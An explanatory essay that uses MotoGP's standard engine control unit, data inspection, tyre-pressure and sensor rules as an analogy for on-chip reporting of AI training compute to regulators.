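# The MotoGP standard engine control unit as a model for on-chip reporting of AI compute use

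## The 2014 rule and the proposal to report AI compute from the chip

MotoGP is the premier class of world-championship motorcycle road racing. The Fédération Internationale de Motocyclisme (FIM) governs the sport, and a company long known as Dorna organises the championship. Since 2014 every motorcycle in the class has had to carry the same engine control unit (ECU), the computer that manages the engine. The unit contains a data recorder, and the championship's Technical Director, who enforces the technical rules, can inspect it.

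AI regulators seem to face a similar measuring problem. Companies produce large AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A government that wants to regulate the largest models needs to know how much computation went into each one, but it mostly has to take the company's word for it. Honda, Yamaha and Ducati guard their engineering closely, yet the championship got an identical recorder into all of their motorcycles. Perhaps governments could get a recorder into AI chips in the same way and read the amount of computation from the hardware.

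The MotoGP comparison is an analogy to test, not an established policy proposal. One weakness is that a racing team runs its own motorcycle, while much AI training happens on chips rented from cloud providers.

### What the unit does

An ECU works in a loop. Sensors measure the motorcycle's state, the ECU's software calculates what the engine should do next, and the ECU sends signals to actuators, the parts that carry out its commands, such as fuel injectors and ignition coils. The software's strategies include traction control, which limits wheelspin, and anti-wheelie, which keeps the front wheel down (MotoGP, 2023). The Italian supplier Marelli, formerly Magneti Marelli, designs the hardware for every team.

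The datalogger stores sensor and engine readings over time for later review, and controls nothing. Each quantity it stores, such as engine speed or tyre pressure, is called a channel. One rule relied on this separation between recording and control. Under the principles agreed for 2016, which photo.gp's *MotoGP Electronics Regulations* (2015) reproduces from the official rulebook, each manufacturer could nominate one additional sensor of its choice, provided that the signal went only to the internal datalogger and never to the software managing the engine or chassis. A counter of computation on an AI chip would be a channel of this kind, since it would record the work without influencing it.

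### What teams had to carry from 2014

The Grand Prix Commission, the rule-making body on which the FIM, Dorna, the teams and the manufacturers each have a seat, developed the rule over several meetings. On 10 November 2012 it made the organisers' ECU and datalogger compulsory from 1 January 2014. According to Roadracing World's *FIM/Dorna Officials And Manufacturers Reach Compromise On Use Of Spec ECU* (2012), the decision would become final only once Dorna and the manufacturers had signed contracts for supplying machines and engines to other teams. Those talks succeeded, and the commission confirmed the rules on 6 April 2013 (Roadracing World, 2013).

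The fuller version came out of a meeting at the Sachsenring circuit in Germany on 13 July 2013. Roadracing World's *FIM Grand Prix Commission Announces 2014 MotoGP Factory And Non-Factory Technical Rules* (2013) carries the text, which has two parts:

- By default, an entry had to use the official ECU, "including an internal datalogger", together with the official software package.
- A manufacturer could enter up to four riders with "Factory" status. Their machines had to use the official ECU too, but the manufacturer could write its own software for it, in exchange for less fuel and fewer engines.

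So from 2014 all entries used the same hardware, but their software could differ. According to Honda's guide to the 2014 rules, *ファクトリーオプションとオープンカテゴリーの話*, Marc Márquez and Dani Pedrosa were among four Honda riders who entered under the factory option and ran Honda's own software on the standard unit. Nicky Hayden and Hiroshi Aoyama were among four other Honda riders who used the official software in what had come to be called the Open category.

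In a 2013 interview with Cycle News, Corrado Cecchinelli, who was helping to implement the common ECU, explained that teams on the full official package would never be able to program the software. They could calibrate it by entering numbers to suit their own machine and rider, but unlike factory teams, they could not rewrite its strategies. Asphalt & Rubber's *Would Honda Really Quit MotoGP over a Spec-ECU?* called the 2014 rule a small victory for Dorna because the championship had regulated only the hardware.

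Dorna wanted more than that, and the wording of the revised rulebook helped. A second Asphalt & Rubber article, *The Newspeak of MotoGP's Rules for 2014*, pointed out that the rulebook now treated the official software as the norm and the factories' own programs as an exception. It noted that nothing concrete had changed, but that an exception is easier to remove than a rule is to change. The article predicted that the exception would be removed in 2017, but on 18 March 2014 the commission voted unanimously to make the championship's ECU and software mandatory for all entries from 2016, a decision printed in Roadracing World's *MotoGP* (2014).

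For 2016, the championship based the common software on the program that Open entries had been running. Manufacturers that wanted to help develop it had to stop developing their own software by 30 June 2015. In qualifying and races, the 2016 rules let teams connect only homologated sensors, apart from the one nominated extra. Homologated sensors were approved models that every team could buy from the same supplier at the same price. The rules also limited which other devices could exchange signals with the ECU.

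On-chip reporting of AI compute resembles the MotoGP arrangement of 2014 and 2015, when factory teams ran their own software on a mandatory ECU that contained the recorder. An AI developer whose chips had to contain a counter would be in much the same position. The 2016 rule, which made the software common too, has no plausible counterpart in AI, because making every developer run the same training program would abolish what they compete on. MotoGP kept the earlier arrangement for only two seasons, so the standard ECU's long record is mostly from the easier case since 2016, in which teams share both hardware and software.

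MotoGP says the common ECU keeps costs from spiralling and the competition close; reporting was not its main purpose. According to Oxley (2016), in *Neurons win out over digits*, Dorna's reasons for the 2016 step were lower costs, a smaller gap between the front and back of the grid, and easier entry for new factories. Manufacturers who accepted the unit therefore got a cheaper and more even contest along with a recorder. A chip company asked to add a compute counter would not automatically get comparable benefits.

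### Whether the unit supplies data to the governing body

The MotoGP announcements do not require the standard unit to supply data to the governing body. The November 2012 decision made the organisers' datalogger compulsory, and the July 2013 decision did the same for an ECU with a datalogger inside. Neither requires anyone to hand over a file, lists the channels that officials may read, or sets a deadline for officials to receive data.

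The rulebook then in force does not fill the gap. In the first edition of the 2013 regulations, which the FIM (2013) printed at the end of January, the article on MotoGP electronics (Art. 2.4.3.5) has only two items. One bans satellite positioning except for units that the organisers supply for media and promotional use. The other permits tyre temperature and pressure sensors. The only data transfer in the article is from the organisers to the teams, who may receive the positioning data after a session. The detailed ECU provisions for 2014 went into a revised edition later in 2013, and they may have imposed more than the compulsory recorder that the announcements establish.

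Outsiders saw very little of what the recorders held. *Datarecording in der MotoGP* (2016), published in the German magazine Motorrad that September, reported that data from the engine electronics of MotoGP machines had until then been hidden from the public. Magneti Marelli had just published recordings for the first time, taken from Bradley Smith's Yamaha. By then the common recorder had been compulsory for more than two seasons. The article doesn't establish what officials could see in private, but it shows that requiring a standard recorder does not automatically make the data public.

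Under current rules, teams must comply when the Technical Director or the official tyre supplier asks to check tyre parameters, which may include pressure and temperature data (MotoGP, 2025). This lets them request particular readings, which is much narrower than receiving a continuous feed of everything the machine records.

A law could require a counter in every AI chip and leave the count with the chip's owner. It could also let an inspector read the count on request, which is roughly how MotoGP handles tyre data. Or it could require the chip to send its count to a regulator automatically. "On-chip reporting" suggests automatic sending, but as far as the announcements and the tyre rule show, MotoGP is a precedent for a recorder with a limited right to inspect its data.

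### Why regulators count compute

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) used in data centres or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further, usually on thousands of linked chips. The amount of computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of computation.

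A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, in FLOP, above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A single chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would need more than 300 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days if they all ran at full speed.

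Operations are an odd thing to regulate, since nobody is harmed by a multiplication. The case for counting them begins with how hard it is to measure anything better. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not speak for the UN itself, the authors observe that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, because the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough. Computing power is more tractable, and the board gives five reasons:

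1. Advanced models need it. The amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which compounds to about a million-fold.
2. Large amounts of it are visible, because they take the form of buildings full of hardware.
3. Somebody can withhold it. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while a chip is a physical object in one place.
4. It comes in quantities that an inspector can measure, such as operations per second, memory, and the connections between devices.
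5. Few companies control it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

Measurability is the reason that most resembles racing, because a recorder could store compute as a channel. But FLOP is only a proxy for what the model can do, which is what regulators care about, and the relationship between the two changes over time. If training compute doubles every six months, the largest runs will be about 64 times bigger after three years, and a threshold that once caught only the largest runs will catch a much broader group.

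The concentration of chip manufacturing only loosely resembles Marelli's position as sole supplier of the ECU, because TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs. Marelli designs one unit that every team fits, whereas a standard counter would have to be built into the designs of several competing firms.

### What a reading from the chip would add

The measures that the board surveyed in the EU, the United States and China combine audits by oversight bodies with self-reporting, in which developers document their own systems and submit the results. The board considers self-reporting no substitute for external oversight. When a developer reports its compute use, it holds the training logs and calculates the total itself. If the total is close to a threshold, the developer has a motive to count in its own favour, and a regulator who receives only the total has no second measurement to compare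 it with.

On-chip reporting would provide the second reading. In its simplest form, each chip would keep a running count of the operations it performs and report that count with an attestation. This is a signed statement, which others can check, of which device the chip is and what software it runs. Someone would then add up the counts from all the chips in the run and compare the total with the developer's figure.

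The board groups such ideas under the wider heading of hardware-enabled mechanisms and sees two advantages in them. A developer could prove something about a training run without showing the verifier any further sensitive information. The check also would not depend on having enough auditors for a growing number of very large computations. The board finds the approach most attractive where the parties, such as rival states, cannot agree on an auditor they all trust. MotoGP has never had that problem, because all the teams race under one Technical Director.

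Some of these mechanisms, such as tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, would sit outside the chip and could be fitted to existing hardware. They could show how much energy a chip draws and how much it communicates with other chips, but not what it is computing. A counter inside the chip would measure the computation more directly, but it has to be designed in before manufacture. The board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and to spread to enough of the world's chips. By comparison, MotoGP made its unit compulsory less than fourteen months after the November 2012 decision, using a product that some teams were already racing with in 2013.

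Experts do not agree that the AI version can work at all, at least between states. The estimates that the board collected run from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale, at the hopeful end, to outright impossibility. That spread is too wide to settle by analogy. The racing precedent is more useful for breaking the proposal into parts that one can examine separately, and there are four of them:

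1. Who reads the record? MotoGP has one Technical Director. For a chip the reader might be a regulator, the cloud provider that owns it, or a foreign government, and the customer whose work is running on it may object to any of them.
2. Are the readings true? Whoever runs the machine has an interest in what the recorder shows, and in the AI case may also control the software around it.
3. Does the recorder count the right quantity? Tyre pressure is one number from one wheel. The compute of a training run is a sum over thousands of chips, which may also have been doing other work.
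4. Who can compel everyone to carry it? A motorcycle without the standard ECU cannot enter a MotoGP race. An AI chip without a counter would still train models.

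## How the governing body reads data from the standard unit

The Technical Director reads data from a MotoGP motorcycle by plugging a computer into its ECU, normally after a timed practice, a qualifying session or a race. Art. 2.4.3.5 of the current championship regulations (FIM, 2026) covers who may connect to the unit, what they may copy and when they must delete it. The article is far more detailed than the 2012 and 2013 announcements that made the recorder compulsory.

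### The inspection, step by step

The Director, currently Danny Aldridge, may check the software version and the data on any machine at an official race event. The check runs as follows:

1. He chooses which machines to check. The check takes place in parc fermé, the closed area where officials hold motorcycles after a session, and no team member may get at a chosen machine first without his consent.
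2. He or an appointed deputy connects the approved computer to the ECU. Nobody else may make the connection, though one person from the team and one from the ECU supplier may be present.
3. The computer runs the supplier's checking tool, which verifies that the motorcycle has the official software.
4. If he also wants recorded data, he tells the team which channels he will check, and he may download only those.
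5. He analyses the data on the same computer, under the supervision of the team or the manufacturer. He may ask for someone from the ECU supplier to help.
6. Once the data has confirmed that the motorcycle complies with the regulations, he must delete it immediately.
7. The team gets the motorcycle back when he agrees to release it.

Throughout, nobody may take data off the computer or pass it to a third party without permission from the team or the manufacturer.

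The Director may read any channel to check compliance. The article does not list readable channels or require him to have a particular suspicion. A manufacturer cannot withhold a sensitive channel, but the limits on what happens after he takes the data give it some protection. It knows which channels he has taken, has someone present while he studies them, and can expect the copy to be deleted.

The duty to delete covers data that passes the check. The article sets no deadline for deleting data that reveals a breach, presumably because officials would need it as evidence.

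### The approved computer

The computer has to meet its own set of conditions:

- It is always the same machine, and officials must tell the manufacturers' association (MSMA) before they replace it.
- It has a password and an encrypted hard drive.
- Its USB, SD card and CD access is locked and its wireless connection disabled. Only the Ethernet port stays open, because the ECU connects through it.
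- It has the minimum operating system needed to run the checking tool, and officials may use it for nothing else. The article specifically rules out internet browsing.
- It stays in the Director's possession and control.

The ECU supplier's staff may access this computer only to load the checking tool. If the Director cannot attend, his deputy must be a full-time member of the Director's staff and cannot work for the software supplier.

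The Director needs Marelli's tool and sometimes its help, because Marelli knows the ECU better than any official does. But Marelli also supplies every manufacturer on the grid, and each would worry about what Marelli's engineers might learn from a rival's data. The procedure's limits therefore let the Director use Marelli's software while keeping control of the inspection.

An AI regulator would probably depend on chip designers in the same way. The company that designed a counter would know best how to read it, and might have to write the software for doing so. That company may also sell to all the developers under inspection, or compete with some of them. A dedicated computer that the regulator controls would be a cheap precaution to copy.

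### Checking channels and the unpublished agreement

Teams may also have to hand over logs themselves under a rule on calibration parameters, the numbers they enter into the official software. Once the motorcycle is running on track, nobody may change these numbers until it is stationary or the session is over, but the rider may switch by hand between preset groups of them.

To check this, the Director can require a team to deliver logs of certain "Checking Channels" to the ECU supplier, which updates the list of these channels with each new version of the official software. The team has more warning of what officials may want than it does in the parc fermé inspection, because the list exists beforehand, but less control over the data, because the logs go to the supplier.

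The conditions for handing over these logs are in a separate agreement with the manufacturers, not in the rulebook. The provision refers to a later clause headed "Datalogging", whose single sentence allows the Organiser to request checks of data acquisition channels on the terms of that agreement. The agreement appears never to have been published, so an outsider cannot tell how many channels it covers, how long the supplier may keep the logs, or whether a manufacturer may refuse.

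The datalogging clause gives the right to ask for data to the Organiser, a commercial company, but the detailed safeguards of the parc fermé procedure apply to the Director's computer, which leaves a gap in the precedent. The manufacturers are a party to the agreement and are unlikely to have given up protections they insisted on elsewhere, but that is only an inference. A private agreement like this can work between one organiser and a few manufacturers who meet at every race. A public regulator would find such an arrangement harder to defend, because it would bind companies that did not negotiate the terms.

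### When officials gained the right to download channels

The Director gained the power to download named channels several years after the recorder became compulsory. In the January 2018 regulations, the FIM (2018) already required the approved computer, with the same encryption and locked ports, but the Director could use it only to verify the software version. The checking channels and the separate agreement were in place by then.

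The FIM (2019) widened the procedure a year later, in the sixth season of the compulsory unit. It changed the heading from "version checking" to "version and data checking" and added the named channels, the supervised analysis and the deletion. The procedure is the same in substance in the January 2023 edition (FIM, 2023) and the current one.

Officials could use ECU data in some cases before that. MotoGP's *Decision of the Grand Prix Commission in Brno* (2016) concerned races in which riders swap to a second motorcycle. A mechanic holding the replacement could pull in the clutch lever, but only the rider could select a gear. Officials could establish a breach from ECU data, and the penalty was automatic disqualification. The decision does not explain how officials would obtain the data, but they would most likely request it from the team on terms like those in the 2018 text.

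The championship put the recorder into every machine before it published detailed terms for direct inspection. Manufacturers could tolerate that order because they have a seat on the commission that writes the rules and could expect to be consulted about the terms. An AI developer would have more reason to worry if it were asked to accept a counter in its chips before the rights to read it were defined.

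### Tyre pressure, the most closely monitored reading

The electronics article sets its strictest rules for tyre pressure. Every motorcycle must carry pressure and temperature sensors in both wheels, and teams must log the readings whenever the wheels are on the machine. The article does not require continuous recording of other channels as explicitly. The Director or his deputy may check tyre data at any time, using the approved computer, and must delete it once it conforms to the tyre supplier's limits.

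This access used to be narrower. Under the 2020 edition (FIM, 2020), officials normally took tyre readings with a hand-held radio receiver, "so only tyre data is taken". They could ask for the logged data in exceptional circumstances, such as an incident or a safety concern. The 2018 edition had the same wording. By January 2023 the rules had dropped the receiver, and the approved computer was the only permitted means of taking the data.

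The same revision reduced the role of the tyre supplier's staff. In 2020 they could check pressures themselves, but the current electronics article only lets one of them attend the Director's check. The separate article on tyres still requires teams to comply when the supplier asks, so the two articles are not fully consistent.

Officials could not use hand-held readings in the pit lane to enforce the pressure limit the way they do now. *What are the MotoGP tyre pressure rules in 2026?* (2026), published by the news site Crash, reports that Michelin, the tyre supplier, had raised safety concerns about teams that deliberately ran low pressures, and that the championship introduced a new monitoring system midway through 2023. Until then, teams had checked pressures with their own sensors from various suppliers, according to MotoGP's *Tyre Pressure Monitoring System goes automatic* (2023). The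 new system put the same equipment on every bike.

The system takes a reading every second. According to MotoGP (2024), a rider must keep to the minimum tyre pressures for 60 per cent of the laps in a race of more than 15 laps, and for 30 per cent in the shorter Saturday Sprint or a restarted race of 7 to 15 laps. In a race of six laps or fewer, each tyre needs only two consecutive readings that comply. The limits apply only when both tyres are slicks, the treadless type for dry tracks, and do not apply in races where riders may change machines because of the weather.

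In 2026 the minimum tyre pressure is 1.80 bar at the front and 1.68 bar at the rear. If a rider breaches either limit, officials add 16 seconds to the rider's time after a grand prix, or 8 seconds after a Sprint.

The championship had originally planned to disqualify offenders from 2024, after a 2023 season in which a first offence brought a warning and later ones brought rising time penalties. But reliable readings showed how often teams missed the limit, and stewards recorded 24 breaches in the twelve rounds after the system arrived. Crash's article points out that disqualification at that rate would have wrecked the results. The championship instead settled on fixed time penalties and lowered the minimum front tyre pressure from 1.88 bar. It also raised the required share of laps in a full race from 50 to 60 per cent.

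#### A penalty in Catalonia

The 2026 Catalan Grand Prix shows how the data can affect a result. After several restarts, the final race ran over 12 laps instead of 24, so riders had to comply for 30 per cent of the distance, or 3.6 laps. *UPDATED 2026 Catalunya MotoGP Race Results after penalties* (Crash, 2026) lists Joan Mir second for Honda in the provisional result, 1.250 seconds behind Fabio Di Giannantonio.

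Stewards investigated six riders for low tyre pressure and penalised five by 16 seconds each. The sixth, Pecco Bagnaia, was not penalised because his wheel rim was leaking. The penalty dropped Mir to 13th, 17.250 seconds behind the winner, and Honda lost its first podium of the season. Autosport's *Final Catalan GP results as five riders penalised* reported that the final results came out more than two hours after the race.

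In *Joan Mir questions "strange" Catalunya MotoGP tyre pressure penalty*, another Crash report, Mir called his shortfall "super tiny" and complained that the race was as short as a Sprint and used the Sprint's threshold, yet carried the penalty for a full grand prix. In *Pramac explains Miller, Razgatlioglu MotoGP penalties* (2026), Gino Borsoi, whose team had two of the five riders, said so many had missed the limit because tyres gain pressure as they warm up, and a short race on a slippery track gave them little time to warm. A rider's front tyre also gets hotter when following another motorcycle than when riding alone, so teams have to guess how the race will unfold before it starts.

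A compute threshold would be similarly abrupt. A training run slightly above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would carry the same legal duty as one far above it, while a run slightly below would carry none, so small errors in the reading would matter a great deal to a developer near the threshold. Developers have an easier task than Borsoi's technicians because they plan the size of a run and can leave a margin.

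In Bagnaia's case, the record helped the competitor. A rider can avoid the penalty only if data and a physical examination prove a technical fault such as a leak. Similarly, under the tyre rules, a team that wants to replace a damaged tyre may have to submit lap charts and logger data to support its claim. A developer accused of exceeding a threshold might also want to use its chips' records in its defence, for instance to prove that some of the chips were doing other work during the period.

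Roadracing World's *MotoGP & FIM Wild Cards Limited For 2026 and Banned For 2027* (2026) reports that the monitoring will continue in 2027, when Pirelli replaces Michelin as tyre supplier. Pirelli may still ask for different limits, percentages and penalties.

### Broader disclosure in a junior series and in GPS data

Teams in other parts of the sport disclose more. FIM Europe's *2021 FIM CEV REPSOL Regulations* (2021) required teams in a junior series to use a list of channels from Dellorto, an Italian supplier, and to give the Organiser their data files on request for technical controls. The Organiser could request whole files, while the MotoGP procedure allows only named channels. The clause also requires neither supervision by the team nor deletion afterwards. Junior teams probably had less to hide, because they could change only the settings offered in the supplied software, while a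 MotoGP manufacturer's logs might reveal years of engine development.

The 2018 rulebook still allowed the organisers to give teams GPS data after a session, but the 2020 edition no longer included this permission. Teams are now banned from using GPS, and the only exceptions are the organisers' own units and GPS in riders' airbag suits. The suit makers and the organisers may use the suit data only for crash analysis and must not share it with manufacturers, teams or riders. From 2027, according to MotoGP (2024), every team will receive the GPS data of all riders after each session.

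*GPS sharing* (Crash, 2024) reports that the rider Jack Miller objected, saying that racing is about gaining an edge and that no rider should have to tell rivals where he is faster. Carlos Ezpeleta, then Dorna's chief sporting officer, stressed that teams would never get the data live. He expected it to help with safety and crash investigations, and to interest fans. The article suggests that the manufacturers agreed because they could already extract much of the same information from video, at greater expense.

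The GPS plan is a weak precedent for compute reporting. It is meant to level the competition, and its data comes from the organisers' own equipment. The data shows where a motorcycle brakes and accelerates, but not the ECU settings that produce that behaviour. A regulator checking a compute threshold does not need to share one developer's figures with the others, and a proposal to do so would lose the support of companies that might have accepted a confidential check.

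### What a request to a chip operator would contain

The inspection and the tyre rules together suggest a design for AI chips: record continuously, and disclose a small part of the record on request to test a stated rule. The continuous recording would have to follow the tyre rule, because a total is useless if the counter was off for part of the run. A request to the company operating the chips would then need to specify six things:

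1. The rule at issue, such as whether a particular training run exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.
2. The chips and the period, with an identifier for each chip and a start and end time.
3. The channels. For a simple threshold these could be each chip's operation count at the start and at the end, with an attestation. The request would not extend to the model, its training data or its code.
4. The tool and the computer that will read the counts, and where the analysis will take place.
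5. The people involved: who reads the data, who watches on the operator's behalf, and whether the chip's designer may help.
6. What happens to the data, including who else may see it and when the regulator must delete it.

A regulator's request for data could be very narrow. For a run on ten thousand chips, the regulator would receive two counts from each chip, subtract the first from the second, and add up the differences into a single total. If the chips are rented, the customer would also want a say in the terms.

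MotoGP's deletion of data would be harder to copy for AI compute, because a developer can train a finished model further, whereas each grand prix starts with a new tyre record. Suppose a model is trained with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in spring and another 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in autumn. Each run is below 10<sup>25</sup>, but together they exceed it. If the threshold applies to all the training a model has received, a regulator that deleted the spring total after a successful check could not add the two totals. It would have to keep the signed total for each run and delete only the counts from individual chips.

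The Director also knows every motorcycle in the race and can send any of them to parc fermé. No regulator would have this advantage at the outset, because a regulator can ask about a training run only if it knows that the run took place and which chips were involved. Inspection on request would therefore need to be paired with a duty on developers or chip operators to declare large runs.

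## How racing checks that the readings are true

If a sensor sent the ECU a false number, the ECU would store it, and a Technical Director who downloaded the channel after a session might see nothing wrong. From 2016 to 2018, MotoGP's rules did not prevent this for one of the most important devices on the motorcycle.

### A sensor with its own processor

The inertial measurement unit (IMU), or inertial platform, is a small box of gyroscopes and accelerometers. It sends the ECU the motorcycle's lean angle and data on braking, acceleration and cornering.

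The lean angle is calculated, as Corrado Cecchinelli, Dorna's director of technology, explained to Crash in McLaren's *MotoGP electronics* (2017). The inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures how fast the motorcycle is leaning over and adds up that rate over time. A motorcycle that starts upright and tips at 60 degrees per second for half a second ends up at 30 degrees. Errors add up too, so if a gyroscope reads one degree per second too high, the calculated angle will be wrong by ten degrees after ten seconds. An accurate IMU therefore needs software to correct these errors. That software runs on a processor inside the IMU, and until 2019 each manufacturer could program its own.

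Dorna had wanted to standardise the IMU along with the ECU. According to Asphalt & Rubber's *Will Inertial Measurement Units Allow Cheating in MotoGP?*, first published before the 2016 season, the factories objected that the standard unit on Open machines had proved too inaccurate. The ECU had a built-in IMU, but Cecchinelli said it went unused for the same reason. So the 2016 rules put IMUs on a list of "Free Devices", which needed no approval and which manufacturers did not have to offer to rivals.

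This freedom mattered because almost all of the ECU's strategies for controlling the engine and chassis use the lean angle. For example, traction control might allow more torque at 52 degrees of lean than at 59. Asphalt & Rubber described how an IMU with a powerful enough processor could work out where the motorcycle was on the circuit, recognise a banked corner, and send 52 degrees when it had measured 59. The official software would work exactly as written, but the rider would get the torque meant for 52 degrees.

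Cecchinelli described several other ways to "dope" the lean angle. An IMU could combine the lean rate with tyre temperature, so that traction control behaved differently on hot and cold tyres. He told Oxley in *MotoGP Mutterings* that it could also add one or two per cent to the angle on each lap, which would make traction control change steadily during the race.

The extra sensor that each manufacturer may nominate for its datalogger was another possible source of false readings. Cecchinelli told Asphalt & Rubber that a team could wire its electronics so that the IMU also received that sensor's signal. Many teams used a torque sensor, so the reported lean angle could vary with torque. He said this was cheating, but "something that I don't think we would find out".

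The rules banned all of these tricks by allowing only the official engine and chassis strategies, but the ban was hard to enforce. A team had to connect a computer to its IMU to set it up for its legal job, and Cecchinelli could not know what else the team did while connected. Legal and illegal corrections would both be lines in the manufacturer's own program that changed the same number.

A false lean angle could give a team only a limited advantage. People in the British Superbike paddock suggested to Asphalt & Rubber that an IMU could act as a second ECU and run the engine directly. Cecchinelli disagreed because the ECU would treat whatever it received as IMU data, so a team could not, for example, use the lean angle to set the ignition timing. Asphalt & Rubber concluded that a factory might at most gain a little more grip in some corners, at relatively great expense.

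### Whether any manufacturer did it

Nobody appears to have shown that a manufacturer falsified its lean angle. When the championship announced a common IMU in 2018, Autosport's *MotoGP tries new clampdown on aero fairings* called such misuse a "practice" of teams, while Crash's *Single IMU in MotoGP from 2019* called it a "theoretical possibility".

Cecchinelli said repeatedly that he did not suspect cheating. Before the 2016 season, he thought the factories wanted to keep their own IMUs mainly because they trusted them. In 2017, he thought some factories were resisting a common unit because their own was better. "I don't think anyone was cheating," he told Oxley in early 2019, though Oxley wondered whether he was being honest or diplomatic.

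Everyone first had to use the common unit at a test that year at Sepang in Malaysia, and the competitive order did not change. This is weak evidence that the factories had been honest, because the results would probably have been the same whether or not they had cheated. Cecchinelli said any advantage from a doctored IMU would have been so small that removing it would make no difference.

### The common unit and the rule on unaltered signals

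In 2017 Cecchinelli did not expect the manufacturers to accept a common IMU, because some of them would threaten to leave. But on 30 June 2018 the Grand Prix Commission confirmed one for the 2019 season, according to MotoGP's *Technical and aero-regulation updates coming soon* (2018). The Commission also introduced a standard layout for the motorcycle's CAN connections, the shared wiring over which electronic devices exchange messages, and limited what devices such as the IMU could exchange with the ECU. That November, it restricted teams to one official model of CAN decoupler, a component used in this wiring (FIM, *Decision of the Grand Prix Commission Sepang MAL 03 November*).

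Official software in the inertial measurement unit (IMU) stops a manufacturer from adding its own formula for the lean angle, and the wiring limits make it harder to supply the tyre temperature or torque readings that such a formula would need.

MotoGP's *Bikes and teams* (2018) justified the change by pointing out that the IMU also computes data, and said the aim was closer racing. Cecchinelli told Oxley that the real benefit was to stop arguments, and that the change would also stop teams from spending money on elaborate IMUs of little use. When every manufacturer programmed its own unit, an honest manufacturer had no easy way to prove it was honest. A standard counter could help AI developers in a similar way, by making it harder for rivals to accuse them of rigging their compute figures.

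Under the current FIM regulations, a sensor that supplies data to the official ECU software may receive only electric power as an input. Its output may depend only on that power and on the physical quantity it is meant to measure. No other sensor or processor may alter the output, which must be "fed unaltered to the ECU".

A team may want to alter a reading to protect its secrets, not only to cheat. In *Ducati’s Gigi Dall’Igna on AI, ABS and MotoGP’s 2027 reset* (Hedge, July 2026), Dall'Igna, who runs Ducati's racing department, supported showing television viewers more live data, but suggested adding "some gain or offset" to the real values before sending them to the broadcaster. This would be harmless on television, but in a compute report, scaling the count down by 20 per cent would turn a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP into one of 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just below the EU's threshold.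 The rules should therefore protect an AI developer's secrets by limiting who may read the count, so that the developer has no excuse to alter it.

Unlike a motorcycle's sensors, an on-chip counter would sit on the same silicon as the circuits it monitors, so there would be no external cable to intercept. But the counter could not determine by itself which training run an operation belonged to, or whether other chips had been used for the same run. If the operator's software supplied that information, the chip would be exposed to false inputs, as the MotoGP ECU was before 2019, and could sign and store a false label as readily as a true one.

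### Checks on the other parts of the chain

#### Registration

Every ECU and IMU on a MotoGP machine at a grand prix must be the official type, unmodified, and listed on the Technical Director's register. This guards against a team fitting a substitute but not against false signals entering a genuine ECU, so the sensors need their own rules. The regulations also ban any device that modifies the ECU's signals on their way to the fuel injectors and other actuators.

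#### Sensor approval

Each manufacturer must submit its sensors to the Technical Director for approval no later than seven days after the final pre-season test. For a sensor from an outside supplier, the manufacturer gives a description and the supplier's identification code. For a sensor it makes itself, it must also state the price and delivery time, and the Director can refuse approval if these are unreasonable. Approval lasts for one season. A manufacturer can add sensors during the season, but it can change the specification of an approved sensor only in exceptional circumstances and at the unanimous request of the manufacturers' association.

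The Director shares the approved list with the association. Every team must be able to buy an approved sensor on the same terms. This rule exists partly to control costs, but it also lets a suspicious rival buy the same model and test it. Approval covers only the model, so a team might still tamper with an individual sensor.

Teams may use unapproved sensors in free practice and warm-up. The extra sensor for the datalogger must be connected with at least 50 millimetres of yellow wiring so that the Director can trace it. If it connects directly to a CAN converter, all the wiring between them must be yellow. Coloured wire is a crude safeguard, but it lets an official see where a signal goes without reading the team's data.

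Tyre pressure has the tightest controls. The standard receiver for the sensors' signals must connect to the ECU with no converter in between. The ECU passes each sensor's identification code to the motorcycle's timekeeping transponder, which makes it harder to swap sensors unnoticed. The Director may also remove any tyre sensor he suspects of sending inaccurate information and have it analysed, even if no rival has complained.

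#### Sealed ECUs in 2015

In the second half of 2015, the championship had to enforce the freeze on the factories' own software, which was a condition of helping to develop the common program for 2016. A factory that secretly kept developing its own software would have gained an advantage over those that had stopped.

The rules that photo.gp reproduces set out how officials would enforce the freeze:

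1. At the German Grand Prix, the first race after the freeze, each factory team had to race with a single, final version of its software.
2. After the race, the Technical Director supervised the removal of an ECU from one of the team's machines and sealed it as a sample. If a manufacturer declared that all its teams used the same version, he could take just one sample for all of them.
3. The Organiser kept the samples until the deadline for protests after the last race of the season.
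4. If a rival protested, or if the Director wanted a check, officials could take another ECU from the same team and compare its software with the sample.

Any difference counted as a breach unless it came solely from a bug fix that the manufacturer had declared in advance. For such a fix, the manufacturer needed the unanimous consent of the factories that had competed in 2014. It also had to give the Director documents explaining the reason for the change, its logic and effect, and the memory locations involved.

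Officials could compare two copies of a factory's software and check that any differences matched the declared ones, without having to understand the software itself. This revealed changes made after the German race, but not a trick already in the frozen version. An AI regulator could compare copies of the software that controls a counter in the same way, but someone would first have to examine the reference copy to confirm that it counted correctly.

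#### Inspection by a rival

Some components, including fuel injectors, ignition coils, dashboards and the wiring harness, remain Free Devices, which need no approval. But one manufacturer can ask to inspect another's. The Technical Director removes the device from a specific machine after the event and gives it to the manufacturer that asked, which has seven days to examine it. The owner may send someone to watch. The results go to the manufacturers' association and, if necessary, to the Technical Director.

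The rules also protect the owner. The inspecting manufacturer may have to pay for damage or loss, and no manufacturer has to accept more than five checks a season. Without the limit, a group of rivals could keep one factory short of parts or use the inspections to study its designs.

The principles for 2016 listed inertial platforms (IMUs) among the Free Devices, which opened a rival's IMU to this kind of inspection. Cecchinelli still thought misuse was virtually impossible to police. Seven days may not be enough to find a few suspicious lines in a competitor's program, though it is enough to take an injector apart. An inspector may also be unable to reproduce, after the race, the signals the IMU received on track.

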